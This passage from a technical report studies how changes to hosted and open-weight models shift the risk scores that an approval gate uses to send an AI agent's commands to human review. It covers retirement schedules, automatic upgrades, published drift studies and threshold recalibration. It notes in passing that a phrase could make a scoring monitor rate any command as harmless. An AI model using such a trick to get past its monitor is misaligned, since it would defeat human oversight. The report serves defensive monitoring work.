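| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024 version) | 2 | 28 October 2025, 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 2 | 5 January 2026, 22 January 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 19 February 2026 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 2 | 14 July 2025, 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 11 December 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 1 June 2026 |

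So a pinned gate would have had to change its scoring model once or twice in about two years, while the model behind `deepseek-chat` changed nine times in nineteen months, across ten releases. Because the providers are different, the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much pinning reduces model changes.

The number of forced changes a company faced depended partly on which model it chose in 2025. A company that started with Sonnet 3.7 rather than Sonnet 3.5 avoided one change, because Sonnet 4.6 was already available when Sonnet 3.7 retired. A company that preferred previews would have done worse. Starting with a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and moving to the Gemini 3 Pro preview when Google shut the first one down would have meant forced changes on 2 December 2025 and 9 March 2026, only 97 days apart.

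These totals include only snapshot changes. Changes to the serving software or safety classifiers, such as those described in the previous section, would add to them.

### Errors and automatic upgrades

When a provider retires a pinned scoring model, the company's requests for scores fail. If its gate fails closed, every command goes to a human, and somebody will probably notice within minutes. This is disruptive, but the company at least knows that the model its threshold was set for is gone.

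An automatic upgrade causes no such failure. On Azure, a customer creates a "deployment" of a model version and sends requests to it. When the version retires, Microsoft can move a Standard deployment to another version while the customer's software keeps running. On 31 March 2026, it moved Standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. If the company's gate had used one of those deployments, it would have received scores from a different generation of model the next day and still compared them with the threshold of 45.

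Before the upgrade, GPT-5.1 was not available as a regional Standard deployment, so customers who wanted to test it would have had to use another type of deployment. Microsoft added the regional Standard option in eight regions as part of the change.

Azure customers with Standard deployments can choose whether and when a model is upgraded. `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` upgrades the deployment when Microsoft picks a new default version, `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` upgrades it when the current version is retired, and `NoAutoUpgrade` lets it fail at retirement instead. An approval gate should use `NoAutoUpgrade`, because a failed request is safer than a score from an untested model, provided that the gate withholds approval when a request fails. Microsoft never automatically upgrades provisioned deployments, which reserve computing capacity for one customer. Customers with preview deployments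 can't choose, because Microsoft either upgrades or ends those deployments.

An engineer who finds that every scoring request has failed may also cause a silent failure by replacing the old model name with the recommended one and leaving the threshold unchanged. Google Cloud's quick instructions for fixing retirement errors are to switch to the recommended model, test the critical features and deploy as usual. A gate could pass a basic test of this kind because the new model would still return a number between 0 and 100. A backup model that takes over automatically after an error can hide the change in the same way.

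Companies can avoid an emergency when a model is retired by tracking its shutdown date. OpenAI publishes a `shutdown_date` field that software can read, and Azure and Bedrock provide similar information. Microsoft recommends that every production application have a named person responsible for its model and a tested fallback deployment. For an approval gate, that testing has to include checking that the threshold still works with the fallback model.

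### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Retirement dates are among the better-documented facts about a model. Abraham and Bucknall created the Silent Updates Scorecard to find out what outsiders can learn about a model version, and applied it to nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbots and APIs, retirement policies, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The answers come from public documentation, terms of service and ordinary API access.

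The mean score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere had 22 points but a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because the questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

All nine providers offer model names that include a date or version, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin. Two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias points to. A company calling an alias from one of the other seven may have to use release notes or API responses to work out which model is scoring its commands, if it can find out at all.

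Changelogs are common but focus on new models and prices. Eight providers keep one, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. The paper gives both three and four as the number of providers that document behaviour changes in individual versions.

None of the nine providers lets an outsider match an API response to the exact system in a published safety evaluation. For example, the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 discusses `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` and doesn't identify which snapshot produced its figures. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed model it had evaluated, although some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions. Six providers also restrict benchmarking in their terms, either directly or through rules about competing products that could cover it, which makes independent checks harder.

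Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosting services on four further questions. AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Replicate goes furthest in identifying versions, labelling each deployment with a content hash, a short code calculated from the deployed files that changes if the files change. Customers can keep calling older versions by their hashes. A host can therefore offer a much stronger form of pinning than a dated name, at least for models whose files it has.

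One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The scorecard measures what providers disclose, so a low score doesn't mean a provider changes its models more often. For a company building a gate, the answers about pinning and aliases matter more than the total score.

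The paper proposes that three kinds of change should create a duty to act:

- A large enough change in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable shift in behaviour across a large, fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component such as the system prompt, safety classifier, routing or computing budget would require the provider to log and disclose it within a set period.

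Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They warn that providers could keep behaviour steady on the test prompts while it shifts elsewhere. A general set of prompts might contain few shell commands and no risk ratings, so it could miss changes that affect approval gates. The rule about components would probably help more, since it could alert a company to check its scores even if the provider saw no change in its own tests. But the rule's examples don't include numerical precision or serving software.

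### Retiring models and keeping them

Serving an old model takes up chips that could run a new one. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. OpenAI told customers in an April 2026 email, which a forum user reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, that it was removing older models to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model.

Safety can also be a reason to replace a model. If someone found a phrase that made a scoring model rate any command as harmless, a company would not want to keep using that model for another year. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire a model early over safety, security or compliance problems. A newer model may also be better at recognising disguised commands, although the company would need to set a new threshold for its scores.

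A replacement model can be better in general and still worse for a particular use, which is the argument for keeping a version stable. In the same forum thread, users complained that a newer speech model did not follow instructions as well as the one OpenAI was retiring, and others objected to losing fine-tuned models, which they had trained further on their own examples. These users chose to post, so their complaints don't show how common such problems are. OpenAI does shut down fine-tuned models along with the models they are based on, and from 6 January 2027 its self-service customers will no longer be able to create new ones. A company that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to rate commands would lose its scoring model eight days later and could not train a successor through the same service.

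Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models forces users to migrate, takes away models that researchers are comparing, and carries risks for safety and for the welfare of the models themselves. The company has committed to preserving its models' weights over the long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but a gate whose scoring model retires in January still has to replace it.

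A company with an approval gate only needs the old and new models to be available together for long enough to compare their scores and reset the threshold. A six-month overlap makes this much easier than a 60-day one, especially if the company needs to collect labels from busy engineers. Longer overlaps cost the provider more, and some customers can pay for them directly. OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer.

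### Running open weights in-house

The strictest form of pinning is to run the scoring model on hardware that the company controls, where no provider can retire it or point its name at another model. This requires a model with open weights, which the developer has published for others to download. The company can save the files, record their hash and check the files against it each time the gate starts.

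To keep its scores fixed, the company has to fix more than the model's weights. It also has to keep the same numerical precision, serving software, settings and type of chip, and test its scores when it changes any of these. If a security patch requires new serving software, the company has to weigh the patch against a possible shift in its scores. It can make that decision on its own schedule while running the old and new systems side by side.

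Hardware is the most obvious cost. A model with 120 billion weights, such as gpt-oss-120b, needs about 60 GB of memory for the weights at four bits each, or 240 GB at 16 bits, plus more for the text it processes. The company pays for those chips even when the agent is idle. It also needs spare capacity, because a gate that fails closed stops the agent's unsupervised work whenever the scoring model is down. Nobody else will correct the model's weaknesses, so a trick that produces a wrong score will keep working until the company finds the problem and replaces or retrains the model.

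The best open model may also be worse than a commercial model at separating dangerous commands from safe ones. If so, the company would be accepting more errors every day to avoid an unexpected shift later. It can estimate how many more by running both models on its labelled commands.

Renting an open model from a host is cheaper, but the host decides when to remove it. AWS plans to remove Llama 3.3 70B, several Gemma 3 models and Mistral 7B from Bedrock on 30 March 2027. Anyone can still download these models, so a company using one for scoring could move the same weights to another host or its own servers. Its scores might shift slightly, whereas the retirement of a closed snapshot would force it to start again with an unfamiliar model.

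## Recorded drift in hosted models and scoring services

When a company rents its scoring model, the provider can change it. Researchers have measured these changes since 2018 by sending the same inputs to the same service months apart and comparing the answers. The studies below covered services that label images, recognise speech, score text for insults, answer questions and choose investments. Several of these services return a number that customers compare with a threshold, and one team counted how many texts crossed a fixed threshold after the service changed. None of the studies tested an approval gate for an AI agent.

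### Confidence scores for images and speech

Before chatbots, developers could rent narrower models. A vision service, for example, takes a photograph and returns labels such as "dog", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer might accept only labels that score above 0.7.

In *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues tracked the vision services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months, resending their two larger image sets every eight days. They did not say which results came from which company. At one service, the top label changed for 16% of the images in one set and 6% in another. Where the top label stayed the same, its confidence score never changed by more than about 0.00001 between rounds, which the researchers attributed to noise. They did not test a threshold, but one at 0.7 would have given the same result nearly every time unless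 the label changed. Two of the services also changed the capitalisation of their labels, which can break a program that looks for an exact match.

In a follow-up, *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!*, Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020) compared one service's responses to 6,680 images in November 2018 and March 2019. The responses had changed noticeably for 331 images, or 5%. On those images the researchers counted 1,054 changes in confidence, with an average increase of about 0.10. These larger changes are consistent with the first study, which tracked only top labels that stayed the same, while the follow-up examined every label on the images that had changed.

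An increase of 0.10 would raise a label's score from 0.65 to 0.75, past a threshold of 0.7. Cummaudo and colleagues did not count how often this happened. They illustrate the danger with an invented fall detector that asks care home staff to check uncertain cases. The vision service starts labelling some people "child" instead of "person", and three months after launch the home complains that its staff have far too many cases to check.

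*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) contains about 1.76 million predictions collected between 2020 and 2022 from commercial services, including those of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and test dataset examined, with accuracy rising in some cases and falling in others. Changes in accuracy also understated how much the outputs had changed. On 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose by 4 points in a year, but about a fifth of its answers were different, so the update had probably introduced new mistakes while correcting old ones.

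Microsoft's speech service is the case most like a drifting risk score. Between 2020 and 2021, its confidence rose by an average of 31.7 percentage points on recordings where its answer stayed the same, while its accuracy on the whole set fell by 1.5 points. Suppose a company accepted any answer with a confidence above 90% and had a person check the rest. With the average increase, a recording that scored 65% in 2020 would have scored about 97% in 2021, and the company would have accepted the answer without a check.

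That threshold is hypothetical, and Chen and colleagues did not apply one to their data. They make the same point, though, with an example in which confidence falls and the threshold must be lowered to keep the human workload steady. In a speech system, results with high scores skip human review, while in an approval gate those with low scores do, so the dangerous direction of drift depends on what the score measures.

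The direction of drift can also depend on the input. Amazon's service for judging whether a review is positive or negative became more confident about English texts and less confident about Chinese ones. If a scoring model drifted in a similar way, its ratings of file deletions could fall while its ratings of network requests rose, and the average over all commands might barely change.

The services that recognise emotions in faces gave nearly the same predictions throughout. On one set of faces, Microsoft's service changed about 3% of its predictions, with almost no effect on accuracy.

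### Toxicity scores and a fixed threshold of 0.5

Perspective is a service that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion by being rude or disrespectful. Researchers commonly call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective to rescore a public dataset of about 100,000 passages. The dataset's creators had split each passage into an opening, or prompt, and a continuation, and had scored them all before September 2020. The new results differed from the originals, and because the texts and the threshold were the same both times, the difference must have come from the service.

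| | Scores published in 2020 | New scores, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole passages scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts rated toxic fell by 46% on these counts, though the paper gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts moved from above the threshold to below it, and only 232 moved the other way. A website that hid every text scoring above 0.5 would therefore have hidden little more than half as many of these prompts in 2023 as before, without any change to its own software.

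The site's moderation did not necessarily get worse. Perspective's developers retrain it to correct weaknesses and biases, and some of the 10,000 prompts may never have deserved a high score. Pozzobon and colleagues counted how many texts crossed the threshold but did not measure error rates against a fresh set of human judgements. Similarly, the operator of an approval gate might know that far fewer commands reach a human, but not how many of the commands that don't are dangerous.

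The dataset probably exaggerates the shift too. It has equal numbers of passages from four bands of the old scores, so it contains much more high-scoring text than ordinary web pages do. Some passages would have reached the top band only because the old model overrated them, and a new model with different errors would tend to score those lower. This can't easily explain a one-third fall in the average score across all prompts, but a website with ordinary comments might have seen a smaller change.

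Scores also changed over much shorter periods. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored outputs in April 2023. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 of its 37 models and stayed the same for the rest, including those HELM had added recently. Most changes were small, but 24 models changed rank because many had similar scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

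A larger drop affected UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. Its developers had generated 25 continuations for each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. These scores averaged 33.2% in their paper, but 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months after publication. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain so large a difference. Perspective's maintainers announce some updates but tell users that they can't announce every one and that scores may change without notice.

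### OpenAI's warning about moderation scores

OpenAI runs a free service that rates text and images for 13 categories of harmful content, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. Its documentation, *Moderation*, warns that the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so "custom policies that rely on `category_scores` may need recalibration over time". The warning was still there in August 2026.

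The field `category_scores` holds a number between 0 and 1 for each category. The service also returns a yes-or-no field, `flagged`, which reflects OpenAI's judgement of whether the content may be harmful. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service marks only violence as a violation. OpenAI can adjust the cut-off behind `flagged` when it upgrades the model, but customers who set their own threshold, such as 0.5 on the violence score, have to notice the upgrade and adjust the threshold themselves.

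In September 2024, OpenAI began recommending a new moderation model in place of its text-only ones. The new model, which also accepts images, had a dated name, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, and an alias, `omni-moderation-latest`. The current documentation uses the alias in all its code examples. The sample response also has the alias in its model name field, so a customer who logged that field might have no record of an upgrade. OpenAI's warning about model upgrades makes no exception for dated names.

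Agent developers may already be using these scores, because the service can check the arguments an agent passes to its tools and the results it gets back. The categories would catch a request for help with a weapon more readily than a command that deletes the wrong folder. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic blocking decisions. It doesn't say how far scores have moved in past upgrades, so its warning is good evidence that thresholds can become outdated, but not of how quickly.

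### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known claim of chatbot drift comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who also worked on HAPI. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mathematics, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, questions that require several pieces of knowledge, programming, medical exam questions and visual puzzles.

One result from the first edition of their paper spread widely. The researchers had asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 answered correctly 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Within three months, the model seemed to have lost its ability to identify primes.

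All 500 numbers were prime, however. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a list of primes, the first pattern earns nearly full marks and the second nearly none, even if neither version can do the arithmetic. GPT-3.5's guesses changed in the opposite direction.

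A later edition of the study added composite numbers and reported GPT-4's accuracy as 84% in March and 51% in June. The June figure is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer on an even mix of primes and composites. The March figure is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that all the versions were equally bad at the task, and suggests that the March version did more than guess, at least with the study's prompt. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the drop to the prompt, which told the model to reason step by step, an instruction the June version was less likely to follow.

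Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model may be able to solve a problem but fail to do so when given a particular prompt. They saw evidence that GPT-4 now behaved differently in response to some prompts, but no evidence that it had lost capabilities. They thought users might need slightly different prompts to get the old results.

This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4 became worse, but it matters little to a company with an approval gate, because the gate uses a fixed prompt and acts on whatever the model returns. If the scoring model can still recognise a dangerous command but now tends to give doubtful commands a low rating, the missed-danger rate still rises. The prime-number test shows an extreme case of such a change, since the model reversed its default answer for when it couldn't determine whether a number was prime.

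GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and more likely to return code with formatting mistakes. It became better at questions that require combining several facts, while GPT-3.5 became worse at them. More refusals or formatting mistakes could leave a gate without a usable score. The study compared dated versions, so it shows what could happen to customers who moved from one to the other, not that a pinned version changed.

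### A pinned model after one year

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated an experiment three times over 13 months to test whether a pinned model version changes, making 248,400 calls in total. Each call gave a language model a startup pitch and a brief profile of the founder, then asked whether to invest and how many euros. Within each pitch, only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university varied. Facchini used 36 names to suggest the founder's gender and one of six origins. The universities were three elite ones (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three non-elite ones (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). With 25 repetitions of each profile, one run took 5,400 calls.

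The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. Exactly a year later, only `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` was still available under the same identifier. Two of the others had been retired, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service that Facchini used.

GPT-4.1 agreed to invest every time in both years, so its decisions differed only in the amounts. On average, it gave founders from elite universities 16,950 euros more than others in 2025 and 12,966 euros more in 2026. Facchini mainly reports such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By this measure, the preference for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37, about four fifths of its former size.

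The statistical significance of that drop depends on whether all 5,400 calls count as independent. If they do, the drop is significant after correction for the nine effects that Facchini tested (p = 0.029). But the calls reuse the same 36 names, and different names might have given a different result. A stricter test that allows for this gives p = 0.585 after the correction, so it doesn't establish a change in the elite preference.

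The same is true of the other eight effects individually. The most striking change was in the advantage for founders with French names, which fell from 0.30 to zero. That change also fails the stricter test after correction, partly because only six of the names were French. A joint test of all nine effects did find a difference between the years (p = 0.005), since changes that are inconclusive individually can still be unlikely to have arisen together by chance. The evidence that GPT-4.1's overall pattern of preferences changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular change.

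GPT-4.1's average investment fell by 4.7%, from 121,283 to 115,622 euros. Facchini mentions this only as a robustness check, but it may be the most useful figure for anyone with a fixed threshold. Facchini's figures imply a standard deviation of about 35,000 euros, so the average fell by about 0.16 standard deviations. For risk scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, an equal shift would be about 3 points. That would matter only for actions close to the threshold, and risk scores may not drift in the same way as investment amounts.

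### What the provider can be held responsible for

Facchini saved the prompts from both years, and the files are byte-for-byte identical, which rules out a change in wording as the cause. It is less certain which model answered in 2025. Facchini's program did not record the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 produced the 2025 answers is the code that requested it.

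Even if that evidence is sound, the answers don't show whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or put a different model behind the same name. Facchini therefore claims only that the identifier returned something different. The cause may have been a change to the configuration of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to OpenAI documentation that Facchini also examined, such changes happen a few times a year and can alter a model's output. Facchini found no document that ties one to GPT-4.1 between the two rounds.

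The other possible explanation is ordinary variation between runs. Facchini ran GPT-4.1 once more in October 2026, five weeks after the second round. The elite preference was 0.38, almost the same as in September. For four of the nine effects, including the elite preference and the advantage for French names, the change over the year was at least four times the change over those five weeks. For three others, including the preference for female founders, it was no more than twice the five-week change. A single repeat is not enough to establish how much the results normally vary.

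Facchini also developed the theory about drift after collecting the first two rounds of data, and describes this part of the study as a check of whether the data fit the theory rather than a confirmatory test. Planning the analysis in advance would have made the joint result more convincing.

### The successors of retired models

Most companies will see a larger change when they replace a model. Facchini compared each of the four original models with the successor its provider offered in September 2026. The table gives the average extra amount for founders from elite universities, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

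| Original and successor | Original | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large, 2024 and 2025 versions | €24,084 | €19,691 |

All four successors still favoured elite universities, but their overall patterns differed from those of the originals. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite preference remains statistically significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day but tested the other successors a year after their originals, so those comparisons include whatever else changed in that year.

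DeepSeek's preference also changed form. The older model funded elite founders only 7 percentage points more often than others, but gave those it funded about 30,000 euros more. The newer model funded elite founders 33 points more often and gave those it funded about 9,000 euros more. Anyone who monitored only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the preference had shrunk.

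The gap in euros did not differ significantly between the two Mistral versions, but the standard deviation of the amounts fell from 106,000 to 39,000 euros. A fund that asked a partner to approve unusually large investments would probably have seen far fewer of them after the switch. An approval gate could likewise catch fewer commands if a new scoring model gave most of them middling scores, even if it ranked them in much the same order.

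On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, which it had released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced the change in its changelog. Ten days later, Facchini requested Gemini 3.8 Flash by its own name and measured an elite preference of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for Gemini 3.7 Flash in September. Customers who kept using the old name would presumably have seen the same increase without changing anything.

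### Stability over five weeks

Some evidence also suggests that hosted models can remain steady. Facchini cites research in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent responses in tests of 18 biases in managerial decisions. In Facchini's own data, the preference for elite universities was positive in all sixteen runs of the main pitch, across five providers.

The October round allows a comparison of five models over five weeks under unchanged names. The figures are Cohen's d for the elite preference, and the last column uses the stricter test that accounts for the choice of names.

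| Model | September 2026 | October 2026 | Change established after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | No |
| Mistral Large, 2025 version | 0.51 | 0.57 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Yes |

The first three models barely changed, though the tests could have missed small shifts. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference halved, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Facchini interprets this as instability rather than drift. A company that measured such a model only once before setting a threshold could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for the model's normal level.

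Claude Fable 5.1 is the exception, and its amounts changed more than the table shows. Exactly 420,000 euros was its answer 4.7% of the time in September and 28.2% of the time in October. If a fund had required a partner's approval for investments of 400,000 euros or more, that amount alone would have sent more than a quarter of October's proposals to a partner. Facchini's code and settings were the same in both months, and the model name in Anthropic's responses always matched the requested name. The October calls ran at two very different speeds, and Facchini repeated the run only once, so the jump could have been a lasting change at Anthropic or a temporary one.

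## How risk and quality scores move between model versions

A company that replaces its scoring model can compare the old and new versions by having both rate the same items. Researchers have done this with research proposals, student essays and conference papers. A stricter model gives lower scores in these tasks, where a high score is good, but would give higher scores in an approval gate, where a high score means danger.

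Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, argue that comparing two versions by the change in their average score misses some of the most damaging changes. They distinguish three ways in which a new version's scores can differ from the old one's.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang write the score that version v of a model gives to item x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

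- z(x) is a list of numbers describing how the item does on each criterion. For a research proposal, the criteria might be soundness, evidence and novelty.
- w_v is a list of weights, one for each criterion. The dot means that the model multiplies each criterion by its weight and adds up the results.
- b_v is a constant that raises or lowers every total by the same amount.
- g_v converts the total into the score that the model reports. A higher total always gives a higher score, at least before rounding.

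Suppose the company's scoring model rates commands on two criteria, damage and exposure of private data, each from 0 to 10. The old version's score is 6 times the damage rating, plus 3 times the exposure rating, plus 5. The table shows how the old version and three possible replacements score three invented commands.

| Command | Damage | Exposure | Old score | Origin change | Order change | Resolution change |
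|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a cache folder | 3 | 1 | 26 | 16 | 20 | 41 |
| Upload a log file to an outside site | 1 | 8 | 35 | 25 | 56 | 41 |
| Reset a shared test database | 7 | 1 | 50 | 40 | 32 | 41 |

With a threshold of 45, the old version sends only the database reset to a human.

In the origin change, the constant falls from 5 to −5, so every score drops by 10 and the reset runs without review. The company can restore all three old decisions by lowering the threshold to 35.

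In the order change, the two weights swap, so the upload now scores 56 and the reset scores 32. No threshold can restore the old decisions, because any threshold low enough to stop the reset also stops the upload.

In the resolution change, the weighted total stays the same, but the new version's score is 40 plus a fiftieth of that total, rounded to a whole number. Every command scores 41, so a threshold stops either all of them or none.

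A table for converting old scores into new ones wouldn't help after an order change either. A command with a damage of 5 and no exposure would have scored 35 under the old version, the same as the upload. Under the new weights, the command scores 20 and the upload scores 56, so an old score of 35 has no single equivalent. Zhang and Yang prove the general result that, if the items vary enough, an order-preserving conversion exists only when the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive number.

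Nobody can read a model's criteria directly from its weights, so anyone checking an update has to infer the type of change from the pattern of scores. A real update can also combine all three types.

### Three open-weight version changes

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. They ran fixed copies of the model files, so no provider could have altered the scores through its routing or filters. The Qwen and Mistral updates did not change the model's size, while Gemma grew from 27 billion to 31 billion weights.

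The models scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had rated the soundness of each one and identified its weaknesses. An anchor set of 48 contained 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals. The other 300 formed a wider pool, and the Qwen and Gemma pool figures below come from 220 of them.

| Version change | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the pool | Clean–flawed separation, old to new | Top 30% replaced |
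|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

The shifts and separation are in standard deviations. The separation is the distance between the average scores of the clean and flawed anchors. The last column gives the share of the old version's top 30% that fell outside the new version's top 30%.

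The newer Qwen model was clearly more lenient than the older one on both sets of proposals, although many people expect newer models to be stricter. This was mostly a shift in the origin of its scoring scale. Gemma's small shift on the pool could be due to chance, and its stricter scores on the anchors were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Gemma's small average shift of 0.11 also conceals a change in the order of its scores. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of the pool that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the highest. The new scores were arguably better, since Gemma 4 matched the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than any of the other five models, but a threshold tuned on Gemma 3 could still have been wrong for Gemma 4.

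Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise. When the same Qwen version scored the pool twice, 24% to 29% of its top group changed, compared with 37% between versions. Repeat scoring changed 24% of the top group for the old Gemma version and 11% for the new one. An engineer who compared a single run of each version would therefore overestimate the effect of the update.

### The collapse of Mistral's scores

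On the pool of 300 proposals, Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score 93% of the time. It had almost stopped distinguishing one proposal from another, so calling it more lenient would be misleading, even though its average score had moved in that direction. With so many ties, which proposals made the top 30% depended largely on the tie-breaking rule.

This did not show in the model's written reasons, which were specific to each proposal, of ordinary length and always in the right format. When Zhang and Yang asked for a list of defects without a score, the new version distinguished clean from flawed anchors somewhat better than its predecessor. The model could still find problems, but its scores no longer reflected them. If a scoring model in an approval gate failed this way, an engineer who read a sample of its explanations might not notice.

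Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning helped somewhat, but changing the temperature didn't. The new version gave about 90% of the anchors the same score under the original prompt, and between 50% and 73% under the reworded one, depending on the temperature. The old version's scores were spread widely with either wording. So the same update can break one company's prompt and leave another's partly working.

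The collapse also depended on the task. Zhang and Yang had the same six models review 48 short Python programs, half with a deliberately inserted bug. Mistral 3.2 was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than 3.1, but its scores remained well spread and it separated good code from bad almost as well as before. Qwen, which had shifted clearly on proposals, showed no detectable shift on code.

Such shifts may occur because the new version knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both Qwen versions and both Gemma versions the same packet of facts about each proposal, which should have closed the gap between versions if knowledge explained it. The packet barely narrowed the gap, and a packet of irrelevant background facts narrowed it at least as much. However, the first packet covered few of the weaknesses that reviewers had found, so better information from an expert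 might have had more effect.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

A company that rents its scoring model can't freeze the weights itself, so Zhang and Yang repeated the test with two pinned OpenAI snapshots, GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April. GPT-5.5 scored the 48 anchors 0.45 standard deviations lower, reducing the average score from 5.96 to 5.25. In 12.5% of cases, only one of the two snapshots gave the proposal a score of 6 or higher.

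The shift was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, on 220 proposals from the pool. For 72 of them (33%), the snapshots' scores fell on opposite sides of the threshold of 6, so a company that had tuned that threshold on GPT-5.4 and then switched would have received a different decision on a third of its items.

To correct for this, Zhang and Yang used the anchors to fit a curve that translated GPT-5.4's scores into GPT-5.5's. The curve could take any shape as long as it never sloped downwards. Disagreement at the threshold fell from 33% to 19% (42 of the 220 decisions). Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the models' ordinary variation from run to run.

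This comparison of threshold decisions was made after the other results were known, so the size of the gain is less certain than it would be from a planned test. The planned test measured whether recalibration helped to select the same top 30%. It could not have shown a benefit, because a recalibration curve that keeps scores in the same order does not change the selection.

In another test, the larger of two DeepSeek V4 models was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the smaller one on the anchors. These models are two tiers of a product rather than successive versions, but a company might well switch from the smaller to the larger in the hope of better scores.

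### Conference papers and the newer Claude and Gemini models

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found much larger shifts in more recent models. Guo had 20 models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before it announced its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as favouring acceptance.

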